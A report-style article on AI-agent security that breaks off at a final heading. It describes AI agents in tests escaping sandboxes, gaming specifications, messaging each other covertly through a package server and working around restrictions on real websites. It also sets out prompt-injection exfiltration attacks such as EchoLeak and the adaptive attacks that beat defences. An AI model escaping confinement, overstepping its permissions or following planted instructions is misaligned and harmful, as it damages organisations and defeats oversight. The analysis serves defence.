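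Waiting before installing new package versions is a simple protection. If Harbeck's build system had refused any version less than a day old, it would not have installed either malicious release, and probably not the LiteLLM ones. The same rule delays urgent fixes, and attackers sometimes exploit a flaw within hours of its disclosure, so a company would need an exception for security updates, with someone checking that each update is genuine. Eric Paulsen of Coder, whom Help Net Security quotes, recommends installing packages from an internal copy that holds only approved versions.

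Outbound traffic control would have been the next barrier. The malicious code sent everything it collected to one address at a public webhook service, a type of service that the intruders at the internet provider also used. On a build machine that could connect only to approved destinations, the code would still have run, but it could not have sent the secrets out.

The weakest control in this case was probably the one on publishing. PyPI removed the first version, but the attacker could still upload another, and none of the reports explains how they got that right. Publishing rights can be very broad. In June 2026 attackers altered more than 140 packages for Mastra, another toolkit, and Microsoft traced this to a single maintainer's account that could publish all of them. Requiring a second maintainer to approve each release would address this, but it would slow releases.

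Removing the malicious code doesn't clean up machines that have already run it. ETN's *Microsoftin Python-paketista tehtiin Troijan hevonen* reports that Microsoft told affected developers to rebuild their environments from scratch and replace every credential within reach. Microsoft's repository for the framework was still closed in late November.

Package scanning also misses attacks that don't install packages. StepSecurity found that an attack on a Microsoft repository on 5 June skipped package installation. Instead, the repository contained malicious settings files that would take effect when a developer opened the folder in an AI coding tool, and one of them included planted instructions for the coding agent. Quick containment mattered more than scanning in this case, and an automated sweep by GitHub disabled 73 repositories in 105 seconds.

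### When nobody is attacking

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks. The models ran in sandboxes without direct internet access and with some of their safeguards switched off. They escaped and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to get the solutions to their test, which makes this an extreme case of specification gaming.

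The agents got out through Artifactory, a shared server that downloads software packages from the internet and keeps copies so that isolated machines can install them. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents began using it to communicate with one another in May, and in early July they compromised it and caused an outage. They then found a different, previously unknown flaw in it and used that to reach the internet. Fortune (2026) adds that they set up a base on an unsecured service that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to the public.

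| Barrier | What happened |
|---|---|
| Block on direct internet access | Agents got around it by having the package server make requests for them |
| Separation between test runs | Failed, because all the runs could write to the same server |
| Patching | Could not help with the zero-day, and agents also found a recently disclosed flaw in a Linux machine under the test environment |
| Limits on access to secrets | Failed, since agents could read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets |
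| Hugging Face's monitoring | Detected and contained the intrusion, after agents had run code on 41 servers |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents gained full control of at least one Hugging Face production machine and downloaded four private code repositories. The secrets they could read inside OpenAI included credentials for the company's security monitoring tool, which an intruder might be able to use to interfere with the tool's alerts.

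OpenAI had time to react. Ordinary logs can record agents leaving each other messages on a package server and then taking it down. The delay in containment seems to have been mostly in deciding that these events were serious. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company called the incident as much a failure of alignment, meaning the models' own conduct, as of security.

Some critics of system-level defences conclude that a capable enough model will always find a flaw in its confinement. Fernandes and colleagues reply that the confinement in this case was incomplete. The sandbox checked the agents' own connections but not those made on their behalf, and the package server gave them much broader access than installing packages required. The researchers recommend keeping the trusted components small, because a large general-purpose server has more flaws to find. This is a good answer, but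 nobody has yet shown that a complete version of such a design can withstand an agent this capable.

The case also complicates the advice to install packages from an internal copy, because Artifactory did roughly that job. A safer internal copy would fetch only approved packages from approved addresses and give the isolated machines read-only access.

At Anthropic, the main problem was that a test environment had been left connected to the internet. The company disclosed on 30 July that three Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests; the earliest incident was in April. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding with a testing partner. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, so it treated real targets as part of the exercise.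 One model published the package that Sharma describes, another attacked outside systems, and a third attacked a real company's website in four separate runs, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

A simple check before each evaluation that the environment could not reach an outside address would probably have revealed the mistake. Anthropic learned of it afterwards by reading transcripts. It began its review on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day. One conventional control worked throughout. The tests ran on dedicated Anthropic infrastructure that had no access to the company's sensitive internal systems or customer data.

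Later checks of the sandboxes themselves were somewhat more encouraging. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports no case of a model breaking the boundary to reach outside resources during evaluations inside the company's own sandbox tooling. Models had taken advantage of various configuration mistakes, but none led to a compromise beyond the sandbox. Anthropic has since added an AI classifier that blocks apparent escape attempts before they run.

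On 9 October Anthropic reported a different kind of overstepping. During evaluations and internal use, Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, usually by working around a restriction instead of stopping. The company called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. That is the bluntest outbound control, and it works for tests that can use copies of websites, but an agent that books freight for Harbeck needs the real ones. A less strict control would let the agent read pages freely but hold anything it submits, such as a form or an order, until a person or a fixed rule approves it.

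### What governments advise

The joint guidance on agents that the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners published in spring 2026 predates all these disclosures. It advises organisations to introduce agents gradually, starting with low-risk tasks, to avoid giving them broad access to sensitive data or critical systems, and to require human approval for actions with serious consequences. The agencies put the ability to contain or reverse a mistake ahead of efficiency.

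Much of this would help with the agencies' examples. The hypothetical agent that disables security updates to keep a system running couldn't do so if its account had no right to change update settings. The mailbox agent that follows a phishing email and downloads malware would do little damage if it couldn't run programs. Starting with low-risk tasks also partly answers the objection about usefulness, because a company can learn which permissions an agent needs before giving it anything important.

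The advice is harder to apply when the work requires the dangerous ability. OpenAI and Anthropic were testing whether their models could break into computers, so they couldn't withhold the tools for it. They could still use disposable machines, keep real secrets elsewhere and check every route to the outside, including those through other programs.

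## What do ordinary controls miss in an AI agent, and do AI-specific defences close the gap?

Ordinary controls miss an attack on an AI agent when planted text gets the agent to do only things it is already allowed to do. AI-specific defences narrow this gap but don't close it. Defences that screen text for attacks usually fail against an attacker who keeps rewording the text. Restricting the agent's actions works better, but often stops the agent from finishing its work.

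### A theft by email, without a click

Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, answers an employee's question by searching the mail, files and chats that the employee can open and giving the most relevant passages to a language model along with the question. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could steal data through Copilot by sending an employee one email. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes the attack. The public catalogue of software flaws lists the flaw as CVE-2025-32711. Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

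The email contained only text, worded as instructions to the employee, and didn't mention AI. It was long and covered topics that staff often ask about, such as onboarding and leave, so Copilot was likely to retrieve part of it for many different questions. When the employee asked one, the model read the outsider's text alongside the company's own documents, followed the instructions in it, and put sensitive information into the web address of an image in its answer. Browsers load images automatically, so displaying the answer sent the information to the attacker. The planted text also got Copilot to leave the email out of its sources, so the employee would have seen at most a broken image.

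*Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier flaw in Copilot, which Microsoft fixed in July 2024. That attack also began with an email and a search of the victim's inbox, but the victim had to click a link. EchoLeak required no click, so a cautious employee no longer had that last chance to stop the theft.

| Step | Ordinary control | What it would see |
|---|---|---|
| The email arrives | Mail filter | Plain text about office procedures, with no malware |
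| Copilot retrieves the email and internal files | Login controls and access checks | A signed-in employee's assistant opening files that the employee may open |
| The model writes data into an image address | Endpoint detection | A browser displaying a chat answer, with no new program or file |
| The browser loads the image | Outbound traffic control | A request to a Microsoft Teams address |
| The data reaches the attacker | Network monitoring | Nothing unusual, because a Microsoft service passes the request on |

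A mail filter might have blocked the email if it already distrusted the attacker's web address, which the message presumably had to include. In their *EchoLeak* case study, Reddy and Gujral (2025) assume that the email gets through, which seems reasonable for a plain-text message with a new web address.

Microsoft had also built defences for this kind of attack. A classifier looked for planted instructions in incoming text, but it let through an email that seemed to be addressed to a person. Another filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but it missed a less common way of writing them. A browser rule allowed images only from a list of approved domains.

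The browser rule, a conventional control, came closest to stopping the attack. It blocked the researchers' first attempt to load an image from their own server. They then found a route through SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing service, but it worked only if the employee accepted an invitation. After more searching, they found a Teams service on the approved list that would fetch outside pages on request. A shorter list that left out this service would have blocked the route without any software having to understand the email.

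Customers couldn't have shortened the list themselves. Ravia knows of no administrator setting that would have prevented the attack. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, about four months after the report, and found no sign that anyone had exploited it.

In a similar flaw called ShadowLeak, data could leave without passing through the victim's computer. Hidden text in an email got ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, which the user had connected to Gmail, to collect data from the inbox and visit a web address containing that data. The request came from OpenAI's servers, where the agent ran, so the employer's endpoint detection might have had no record of it. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August.

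### Why every check passes

Each step in EchoLeak was allowed on its own: reading the email, reading a confidential project file and loading an image from Teams. Together they amounted to theft, because an outsider's text caused the file's contents to be put into the image address.

A check that looks at each step separately and doesn't track where the data or instructions came from gives the same result whether the employee or the outsider caused the step. It can prevent the theft only by forbidding one of the steps for everyone. Ravia compares this to a known problem in operating systems, in which a program with few permissions gets a more privileged program to open files for it.

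Willison (2025) blames a "lethal trifecta" for EchoLeak and similar leaks: access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send data out. Removing any one of the three prevents the leak, and ordinary controls can do that. But Harbeck's invoicing agent needs all three to do its job, so Harbeck can only reduce each one, for example by limiting the agent to one customer's records at a time. Blocking outbound data also doesn't prevent harm that involves no leak, such as a payment to the wrong account.

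To close the gap, a defence has to detect unauthorised instructions in text, or track where text came from and limit its effects.

### Teaching the model to ignore planted instructions

The defences that are easiest to deploy change what the model reads. Spotlighting marks outside text to help the model distinguish it from the user's request. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text to keep the model following it. Neither requires a new model, but as David C of the NCSC pointed out, the markers are just more text in the same stream. Attackers can also present the harmful action as something the user's task requires, and repeating the task then gives the model no reason to reject that action.

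Developers can also train the model to ignore instructions in outside data. StruQ, for example, puts the user's request and the outside data in separate parts of the input and trains the model to respond only to the request. Meta SecAlign is a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 model trained to prefer answers that follow the user over answers that follow instructions in the data. Because these models learn from examples of attacks, they may not recognise an attack that looks different. In tests of StruQ, text imitating the operator's instructions got through.

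Detectors are separate models, usually small, that scan incoming text and flag planted instructions before the agent sees them. Microsoft used a classifier this way in Copilot. According to Ravia, good training data is scarce because planted text can take almost any subject, tone or language. An instruction to log a calendar change by deleting a file could be a genuine office rule or an attack, and a detector strict enough to flag it will also discard a lot of legitimate mail.

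MELON detects planted instructions by running the agent twice, the second time with the user's request replaced by a request to summarise what the tools returned. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, the call probably came from planted text, since the second run didn't include the user's request. An attacker can get past MELON with text that triggers the action only in the first run.

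### Fixed tests and attackers who adapt

Most of these defences looked excellent in their developers' tests. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, retested 12 of them. The earlier tests had mostly used a fixed set of known attack texts, or automated attacks not tailored to the defence. Nasr and colleagues used software that adapts its attacks: it proposes a text, observes how the defended system responds, scores the result, changes the text and tries again. They also ran an online competition in which more than 500 people attacked the defences by hand.

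| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Mark outside text or repeat the request | Above 95% |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Detect planted text | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Detects planted text | 71% |
| MELON | Compares two runs | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

Fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% against Meta SecAlign. Each defence was tested differently, so the 71% attack success rate against PIGuard doesn't prove that it is the strongest. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants together succeeded on every scenario.

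If a product blocks all 560 attacks in a fixed test, that is little evidence that it can stop an attacker who adapts. The true failure rate would very probably be below about 0.5% if future attacks were random draws from the same collection. But an attacker discards whatever fails and keeps whatever works, and needs only one successful wording among an enormous number of possible ones. The 560 attacks may also be easier to block than they look, since developers often design or train their defences with the same published attacks.

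Nasr and colleagues' adaptive tests favoured the attacker, who had plenty of computing power and, against detectors, could see the detector's confidence score. Someone attacking Harbeck's invoicing agent sees at most its replies, and each failed email stays in the mailbox as evidence, so a defence that takes thousands of attempts to break would still be worth having. But an attacker can often practise privately on a copy of a commercial or open-source defence, and participants in the human competition succeeded with only limited feedback. Nasr and colleagues think detectors are useful against unsophisticated attackers, as one component among several.

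Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) reached similar results in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, bypassing all eight defences they tested with success rates consistently above 50%. Adapting attacks to defences has also become easier. In *Locks Tested Without Burglars*, a workshop paper, AI coding assistants read the code of three defences, worked out their hidden assumptions and wrote attacks tailored to them. This raised success rates by up to 50 to 60%.

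### Restricting what outside text can trigger

A more promising approach accepts that planted text will sometimes fool the model, and checks the agent's actions against the user's request.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks every tool call against written rules. Suppose Harbeck's clerk asks the agent to answer a supplier's question about invoice 4471. Before the agent reads any mail, a language model turns the request into rules. The rules let the agent search for that supplier's mail, open invoice 4471 and write to the supplier's address. Progent blocks any call that matches no rule. If someone has planted a request for the customer list in the supplier's email, the agent might try to fetch the list, but Progent blocks the call however persuasive the request is.

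The rules sometimes have to change during the task, for instance if the supplier also asks about invoice 4502. A language model proposes the new rules, and by then it may have read hostile text. Progent therefore compares the old and new rules with a solver, a program that works out mathematically whether one set of conditions allows anything the other doesn't. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that rules P allow, the new rules P′ take effect automatically only if

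A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

Progent can tighten the rules by itself, but loosening them requires approval. In tests on AgentDojo, a widely used set of 97 simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, only 6% of the changes needed approval.

Progent reduced the success rate of AgentDojo's attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%, even though it automatically approved every request to loosen the rules. When a person reviewed the rules, no attack succeeded. On another benchmark, ASB, the success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools and fitted the user's task. Shi and colleagues think a person would also struggle to spot these tools without knowing in advance which ones to trust.

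*DRIFT* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also begins with a plan based only on the user's request. The plan lists the expected tool calls in order, with a checklist of the details each call should contain. The checklist matters because an attacker may want the same action with different details. If the user asks for a flight from Paris to London and planted text changes it to London to New York, the agent still calls the expected booking tool, but the details don't match. The agent can depart from the plan to read something. If a departure would change data or contact someone, a model judges whether it fits the user's intention, and asks the user if it doesn't. Another model removes conflicting instructions from the agent's memory. On AgentDojo, attack success fell from 30.7% to 1.4%.

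CaMeL, a 2025 design, is the strictest. It turns the user's request into a fixed program before the agent reads anything from outside, so an incoming email can supply data but can't add a step. An interpreter then runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from and applies human-written rules about where it may go. At Harbeck, a rule could forbid sending customer data to any address that appeared in an incoming email.

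Nasr and colleagues didn't test Progent, DRIFT or CaMeL, so the low figures come mostly from fixed attacks. There is still good reason to expect these designs to do better against an attacker who adapts, because rewording an email doesn't change a rule that ordinary software enforces. The attacker has to find a gap in the rules or mislead whatever writes them. DRIFT relies on language models for more of its decisions, and the coding assistants in *Locks Tested Without Burglars* successfully attacked it and two other defences.

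EchoLeak also exposes a gap in rules about tool calls. The data left when the browser loaded an image in Copilot's answer, without the agent calling a tool to send it. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) lists attacks through text output among Progent's limitations, and adds that hostile text returned by a tool may lead Progent to relax its rules. The solver catches such a change, but this helps only if someone reads the approval request carefully. To stop EchoLeak, a company using Progent would also need an ordinary control that prevents answers from loading outside images.

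### How much useful work is left

Rules based on the user's request work well when the request determines what the agent has to do, but often it doesn't. For example, a shopping agent may discover only at checkout that it has to fetch a one-time code the shop has emailed it, which wasn't part of the original plan.

*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tests such cases with 60 tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life, and 560 combinations of task and attack. An average task takes about seven steps and involves three applications. Every task requires the agent to change its plan and to follow at least one helpful instruction from outside, such as a request to log in. Only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require replanning, so a defence could score well there by holding the agent to its initial plan and ignoring every instruction it found.

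These are the results for agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, an older model, except that Meta SecAlign is a model of its own:

| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 56% | 38% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 63% | 56% | 31% |
| Spotlighting | 55% | 52% | 28% |
| Protect AI detector | 0% | 1% | 1% |
| PIGuard | 10% | 1% | 2% |
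| PromptGuard2 | 60% | 21% | 27% |
| Meta SecAlign | 55% | 53% | 9% |
| Progent | 7% | 6% | 2% |
| DRIFT | 30% | 27% | 1% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The low attack rates near the bottom are weak evidence of good defence, because an agent that completes nothing is also hard to misuse. CaMeL can't add steps that its program lacks, so it finished none of the tasks. Progent had trouble choosing the right permissions when there were more tools, and over a long task its mistakes accumulated until it had blocked nearly everything useful. The Protect AI detector couldn't distinguish helpful instructions from hostile ones. PromptGuard2 discards everything a tool returns once it detects an attack, including the information the agent needs.

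Meta SecAlign had the best balance of usefulness and security, completing about as many tasks as the undefended GPT-4o agent with a quarter as many successful attacks. But the AgentDyn attacks came from a standard template, and Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks beat Meta SecAlign 96% of the time. A company that relied on this table alone might pick the defence that a determined attacker could most easily break.

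AgentDyn is a better measure of lost usefulness than of security. Li, Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks are weak against recent models. The template succeeded in 5.0% of cases against GPT-5.1 and 0.9% against Claude Sonnet 4.5, and tailoring the attacks to each scenario raised these rates only to 5.6% and 3.0%. Three of the researchers also helped create DRIFT, which did better than Progent and CaMeL, but its result of 30% does little to promote it.

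The test also puts designs that restrict actions at a disadvantage, because the agents were told to finish without asking the user for confirmation. At Harbeck, a clerk could approve an unexpected step, and most of the invoicing agent's work is more predictable than AgentDyn's tasks. Fixed plans and strict rules would probably make that agent only slightly less useful. For a general assistant that handles whatever an employee types, none of the defences in the table is good enough yet.

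### What the developers measure

AI companies now publish prompt-injection results in system cards, the reports they release with new models. The results depend heavily on the agent's environment. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reports that Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without additional safeguards. In the same setting, at least one of 200 attempts succeeded in 78.6% of cases without those safeguards and 57.1% with them.

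These figures also show that attempts aren't independent. If each had a separate 17.8% chance of success, at least one of 20 attempts would succeed 98% of the time, but about 21% of cases still held after 200. Some situations therefore seem much harder to attack than others. Adding safeguards raised the share that held to about 43%, which is a real improvement but not enough to rely on alone if an attacker can keep trying.

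Later models do better. Citing Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5, the company blog Digital Applied (2026) reports that the model had an adaptive-attack success rate of 0.41% in coding, compared with 2.09% for Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario. The 0.41% could be a share of attempts or of scenarios. If it is a share of attempts, and they were independent, an attacker with 200 tries would succeed at least once 56% of the time. Anthropic also reports that Claude Mythos 5, a model of the same generation, achieved the best result so far on a benchmark by the company Gray Swan.

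OpenAI tests its models with GPT-Red, a model it trained to find attacks. In August 2026 GPT-Red's direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the operator's instructions, succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol about 0.05% of the time. Attacks hidden in material the agent read succeeded 3.77% of the time, roughly 75 times as often, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. Hidden attacks succeeded slightly less often against the two smaller models, Terra (3.32%) and Luna (2.94%).

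At 3.77% per attempt, an attacker who sent Harbeck's agent 18 independent emails would have about an even chance of getting one through. This calculation is crude because real attempts aren't independent, and TechRepublic notes that the percentages don't measure the probability of a real breach. GPT-Red learned through self-play, which usually means that attacker and defender train against each other. If GPT-5.6 has adapted to GPT-Red's attacks, an outsider using different ones might succeed more than 3.77% of the time.

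Newer models have since replaced these, and the figures have probably improved. The companies use different tests, so their figures can't be used to rank the models. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI said in December 2025 that some attacks on AI browsers, which read web pages and act on them for the user, will probably persist.

### Harm that looks like the task

The hardest attacks to stop are those in which the agent uses its own rights and tools to do what the user asked, but relies on false information. Suppose Harbeck's clerk asks the agent to pay a supplier's latest invoice, and an attacker who controls the supplier's mailbox has sent an invoice with a different bank account. The agent reads the invoice and pays it, as planned. The invoice needn't contain any instructions, so neither a detector for planted instructions nor a model trained to ignore them would stop the payment. Progent's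 rules would also allow it if they took the account number from the invoice.

A design that tracks where data came from could help if someone had written a rule that account numbers must come from Harbeck's own supplier records. But the agent would then have to deal with suppliers who really have changed banks. The call-back rule solves this, as it does when a human clerk receives the invoice.

Some attacks change only what the agent tells its user. Li, Liu and colleagues give the example of planted text that makes a travel assistant recommend a particular hotel. The agent makes all the expected tool calls, so rules about tool calls can't catch the attack. DRIFT tries to remove such text with a language model, which an attacker can try to fool. Planted text can make an assistant downgrade a security alert in the same way. For important judgements, a company needs to check a source that the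 attacker can't write to, such as the original logs.

Hostile text can also sit in places that these defences treat as trustworthy. An agent chooses its tools partly by reading their descriptions, so whoever writes a description can influence the choice. Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026) reviewed 98 sources in *Agents of Chaos* and found 33 attacks of this type. Other attacks poison an agent's memory or a document collection. Of 34 such attacks, 31 took effect only when the agent later retrieved the poisoned material. A detector that scans each email once, on arrival, may let through half an instruction that becomes harmful weeks later, when the agent reads it alongside other text.

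The same review, which covers sources up to July 2026, coded 452 safeguards that researchers and companies had proposed or tested:

| Purpose | Share of the 452 safeguards |
|---|---|
| Prevent an attack | 54.6% |
| Detect it | 31.2% |
| Contain the damage | 10.6% |
| Correct what the attack changed | 3.1% |
| Recover afterwards | 0.4% |

The counts measure what people write about, which may differ a lot from what companies use. The categories are also less firm than the precision of the decimals implies. Before resolving disagreements, the two coders agreed on a safeguard's purpose in 69% of the cases they could compare. The review counts permission design as prevention and least privilege as containment, though those two practices overlap heavily.

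The evidence on whether the safeguards work is thin. The sources linked 660 pairs of a safeguard and an attack, and nobody had evaluated 382 of them. Truong-Le and colleagues rated the protection strong in 32 of the 278 tested pairs, partial in 107 and limited in 139. Strong ratings cover about 5% of all the pairs, and some may come from fixed tests and not hold against an attacker who adapts.

Containment probably deserves more than 10.6% of the safeguards, because limits such as sandboxes and narrow permissions still work after planted text has changed what the model does. Only two of the 452 safeguards concern recovery. If someone hijacked Harbeck's agent, the company would have to find out which emails the agent had answered since, remove any planted text from its memory and tell the suppliers and customers it had misled. Harbeck can do this only if it has kept records of what the agent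 read and did.

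## How much protection do the layers give together?

Several imperfect layers can together stop almost every attack, but only if they miss different attacks. If one kind of attack gets past all of them, adding even a mediocre layer that catches it helps far more than adding another layer of the same sort. Nobody has measured how often the layers at real companies miss the same attacks, so the examples have to use invented numbers.

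### When layers multiply

Suppose Harbeck's mail filter, login controls and endpoint detection each miss 10% of attacks, and getting past one doesn't change the chance of getting past the next. The misses are then independent, and the share of attacks that beat all three is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%

Now suppose that 5% of attacks are of a kind that all three layers always miss, such as an email from a supplier's real mailbox with hidden instructions for the invoicing agent. The layers still work on the other 95%, so the share that gets through is

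0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 ≈ 0.051, or 5.1%

Almost all of that comes from the blind spot. A fourth layer as good as the others would reduce the total only to 5.0%. An AI-specific layer that caught half of the blind-spot attacks and nothing else would reduce it to 2.6%. Which purchase helps more depends on what the company already has:

| Conventional layers in place | Attacks that get through | After adding another conventional layer | After adding the AI-specific layer |
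|---|---|---|---|
| One | 14.5% | 6.0% | 12.0% |
| Two | 6.0% | 5.1% | 3.5% |
| Three | 5.1% | 5.0% | 2.6% |

On these numbers, a company with one working layer should add another ordinary layer before the AI-specific one. With two or three ordinary layers in place, the AI-specific layer adds more protection than another ordinary one would, even though it catches only half of what it is meant to catch.

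These results depend heavily on the 5%. If Harbeck had no agent reading outside mail, almost no attacks would fall in this blind spot, and a detector for planted instructions would add nothing. Some blind spots also have a conventional remedy, such as the call-back rule for invoices with a changed bank account. The mix of attacks will also change. Once attackers' ordinary methods stop working, they will send more of the kind that does work and look for wordings that get past the new layer, as Nasr and colleagues did in their adaptive tests.

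### A thousand cheap attempts

A 0.1% chance of getting through looks safe until someone tries a thousand times. If every attempt has the same independent chance, the probability of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%

Ten attempts together would have about a 1% chance of success. A human making each attempt by hand might well stop there, but an attacker using software has little reason to. *I keep thinking about these 17,600 attempts* (Lorica, 2026) reports that investigators of the Hugging Face intrusion reconstructed around 17,600 agent actions over four and a half days, or nearly three a minute. These actions were steps in one operation, so they can't simply go into the formula as separate attempts, but they support Lorica's advice to plan for attackers who lose little by failing. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports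 that the NCSC attributes the low cost of such attacks largely to freely available attack frameworks combined with cheap open models or illegal resellers of access to AI services.

The formula overstates the danger from repeating one attack on one target. If Harbeck has patched a flaw, the thousandth attempt to use it fails for the same reason as the first. A 0.1% success rate might mean that an attack always works on one company in a thousand and never on the others. A thousand attempts on Harbeck would then have a 0.1% chance of succeeding, while one attempt on each of a thousand companies would still have about a 63% chance of breaching at least one. So the 63% describes the attacker's prospects better than it describes Harbeck's risk.

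The formula can also understate the danger, because an agent learns from its errors and can try a different route each time. AISI recently tested models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with stronger security controls than its earlier ranges and no deliberately planted way in. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. These results look like a capability threshold, where repeating the attack doesn't help models below it and models above it usually succeed on the first attempt. If each run had been a matter of luck, the results would probably have been mixed.

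AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and Peter Haigh of the NCSC cautions that the test doesn't show whether a model could evade a capable security team. But he thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, which makes the result harder to dismiss.

Incident reports are a poor source for estimating how often attempted attacks succeed. On 24 November 2026, Swiss NCSC's *Cyberattacks involving AI agents* stated that every attack of this kind known to Switzerland's cyber security centre had compromised the victim's systems. YAC News' *Switzerland confirms first AI-agent attacks, with four of five breaching systems* (2026) reports that the centre's director said four out of five had. Neither figure is a reliable success rate, because companies rarely report failed attacks and often don't notice them.

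Counting attackers' tools doesn't solve the problem. The security company Infrawatch found 10,848 services running agentic offensive frameworks on 8,105 machines, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Eurasia Review points out that such counts don't show how many installations were used by criminals, how many attacks they ran or how many victims lost anything. Some installations belong to authorised testers.

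### Estimating the combined risk

In a January 2026 study from UC Berkeley, Jackson and colleagues propose estimating such risks with Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables, called nodes, joined by arrows that show which variables influence which. Each node has a table of probabilities that depend on the nodes pointing to it, and software combines the tables into an overall estimate.

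The blind-spot calculation is a very small Bayesian network. One node is the kind of attack, k, which is either ordinary or blind-spot. It points to three nodes, one for each layer, and the layers are independent once the kind is known:

P(through) = Σ P(k) × P(miss₁ | k) × P(miss₂ | k) × P(miss₃ | k)

Harbeck can also use the network to infer the likely cause of an outcome. If an attack got past all three layers, the chance that it came from the blind spot is 0.05 / 0.051, or about 98%. The attacks that got through are therefore the best place to look for a shared weakness.

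Doubling one layer's miss rate from 10% to 20% raises the total only from 5.1% to 5.2%, while doubling the blind spot from 5% to 10% of attacks raises it to 10.1%. A company in this position would therefore learn more from estimating the share of attacks that all its layers miss than from measuring any one layer more precisely.

Jackson and colleagues want to draw the inputs from benchmarks, exercises in which testers play the attacker, threat reports, past incidents and expert opinion. They treat an expert's estimate as a small set of data, which is larger if the expert is more confident. For example, if an expert thinks a filter misses 10% of attacks, with a confidence worth 20 observations, the estimate counts as two misses in 20 attacks. If a test then finds 30 misses in 100 attacks, the combined estimate is 32 in 120, or about 27%.

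The study acknowledges problems with all of these sources. Benchmarks test narrow skills and establish only a lower limit on what a model can do. Companies that sell security may overstate threats such as phishing. Experts often disagree, and in some areas there are hardly any data on AI-enabled incidents. Someone also has to keep updating both the network's structure and its numbers. There is no data set to check the final answer against, so the researchers suggest indirect tests, such as whether a network given only earlier data would have predicted the GTG-1002 campaign.

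The study uses phishing as its worked example. It sets no threshold for acceptable risk, on the grounds that this is a question for society rather than for statisticians. The final probability will be only as good as the guesses used to calculate it, so for now the most useful part is probably drawing the diagram, which makes people write down which layers they assume to be independent.

### What the agencies advised in autumn 2026

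Governments had to advise companies without such estimates. By November, CISA had responded to numerous incidents involving agentic offensive frameworks at federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure. CISA's alert of 30 November, *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), states that the frameworks increase the speed and scale of attacks but don't change the techniques or weaknesses that attackers use. The alert doesn't give the number of incidents, as MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* notes. On 1 December the FBI promoted Countershift, a six-step approach meant to help organisations prepare, respond faster and report intrusions, according to Zurier's *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (2026).

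The British, Swiss and Irish centres issued advice in the same weeks. Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* compares it with CISA's and finds that most of it is the same, with differences mainly in detail. The shared advice is to expose fewer systems to the internet, patch quickly, require strong login and limit access rights.

| Agency | More specific measures |
|---|---|
| CISA (United States) | Phishing-resistant login, network segmentation, logs on a separate protected platform, alarms for bursts of activity and disabled security tools, rehearsed containment |
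| NCSC (United Kingdom) | Tests that block automated visitors, rate limits on accounts and sessions, error messages that give nothing away, decoys |
| NCSC (Switzerland) | Critical patches on exposed systems within 24 hours, access only from listed addresses or countries, login with a second factor or passkey without exception, regular penetration tests |
| NCSC (Ireland) | Limits on creating accounts, bot detection, monitoring for automated scanning, decoys |

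The Swiss details come from Inside IT's *Cyberangriffe mit KI*. A few of the measures directly counter cheap repeated attempts. A rate limit reduces the number of attempts an attacker can make in a day, and the British centre recommends decoys partly because they use up an agent's time and budget. But all of the measures are conventional, because none of them checks what an AI model reads or decides.

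### Evidence or habit?

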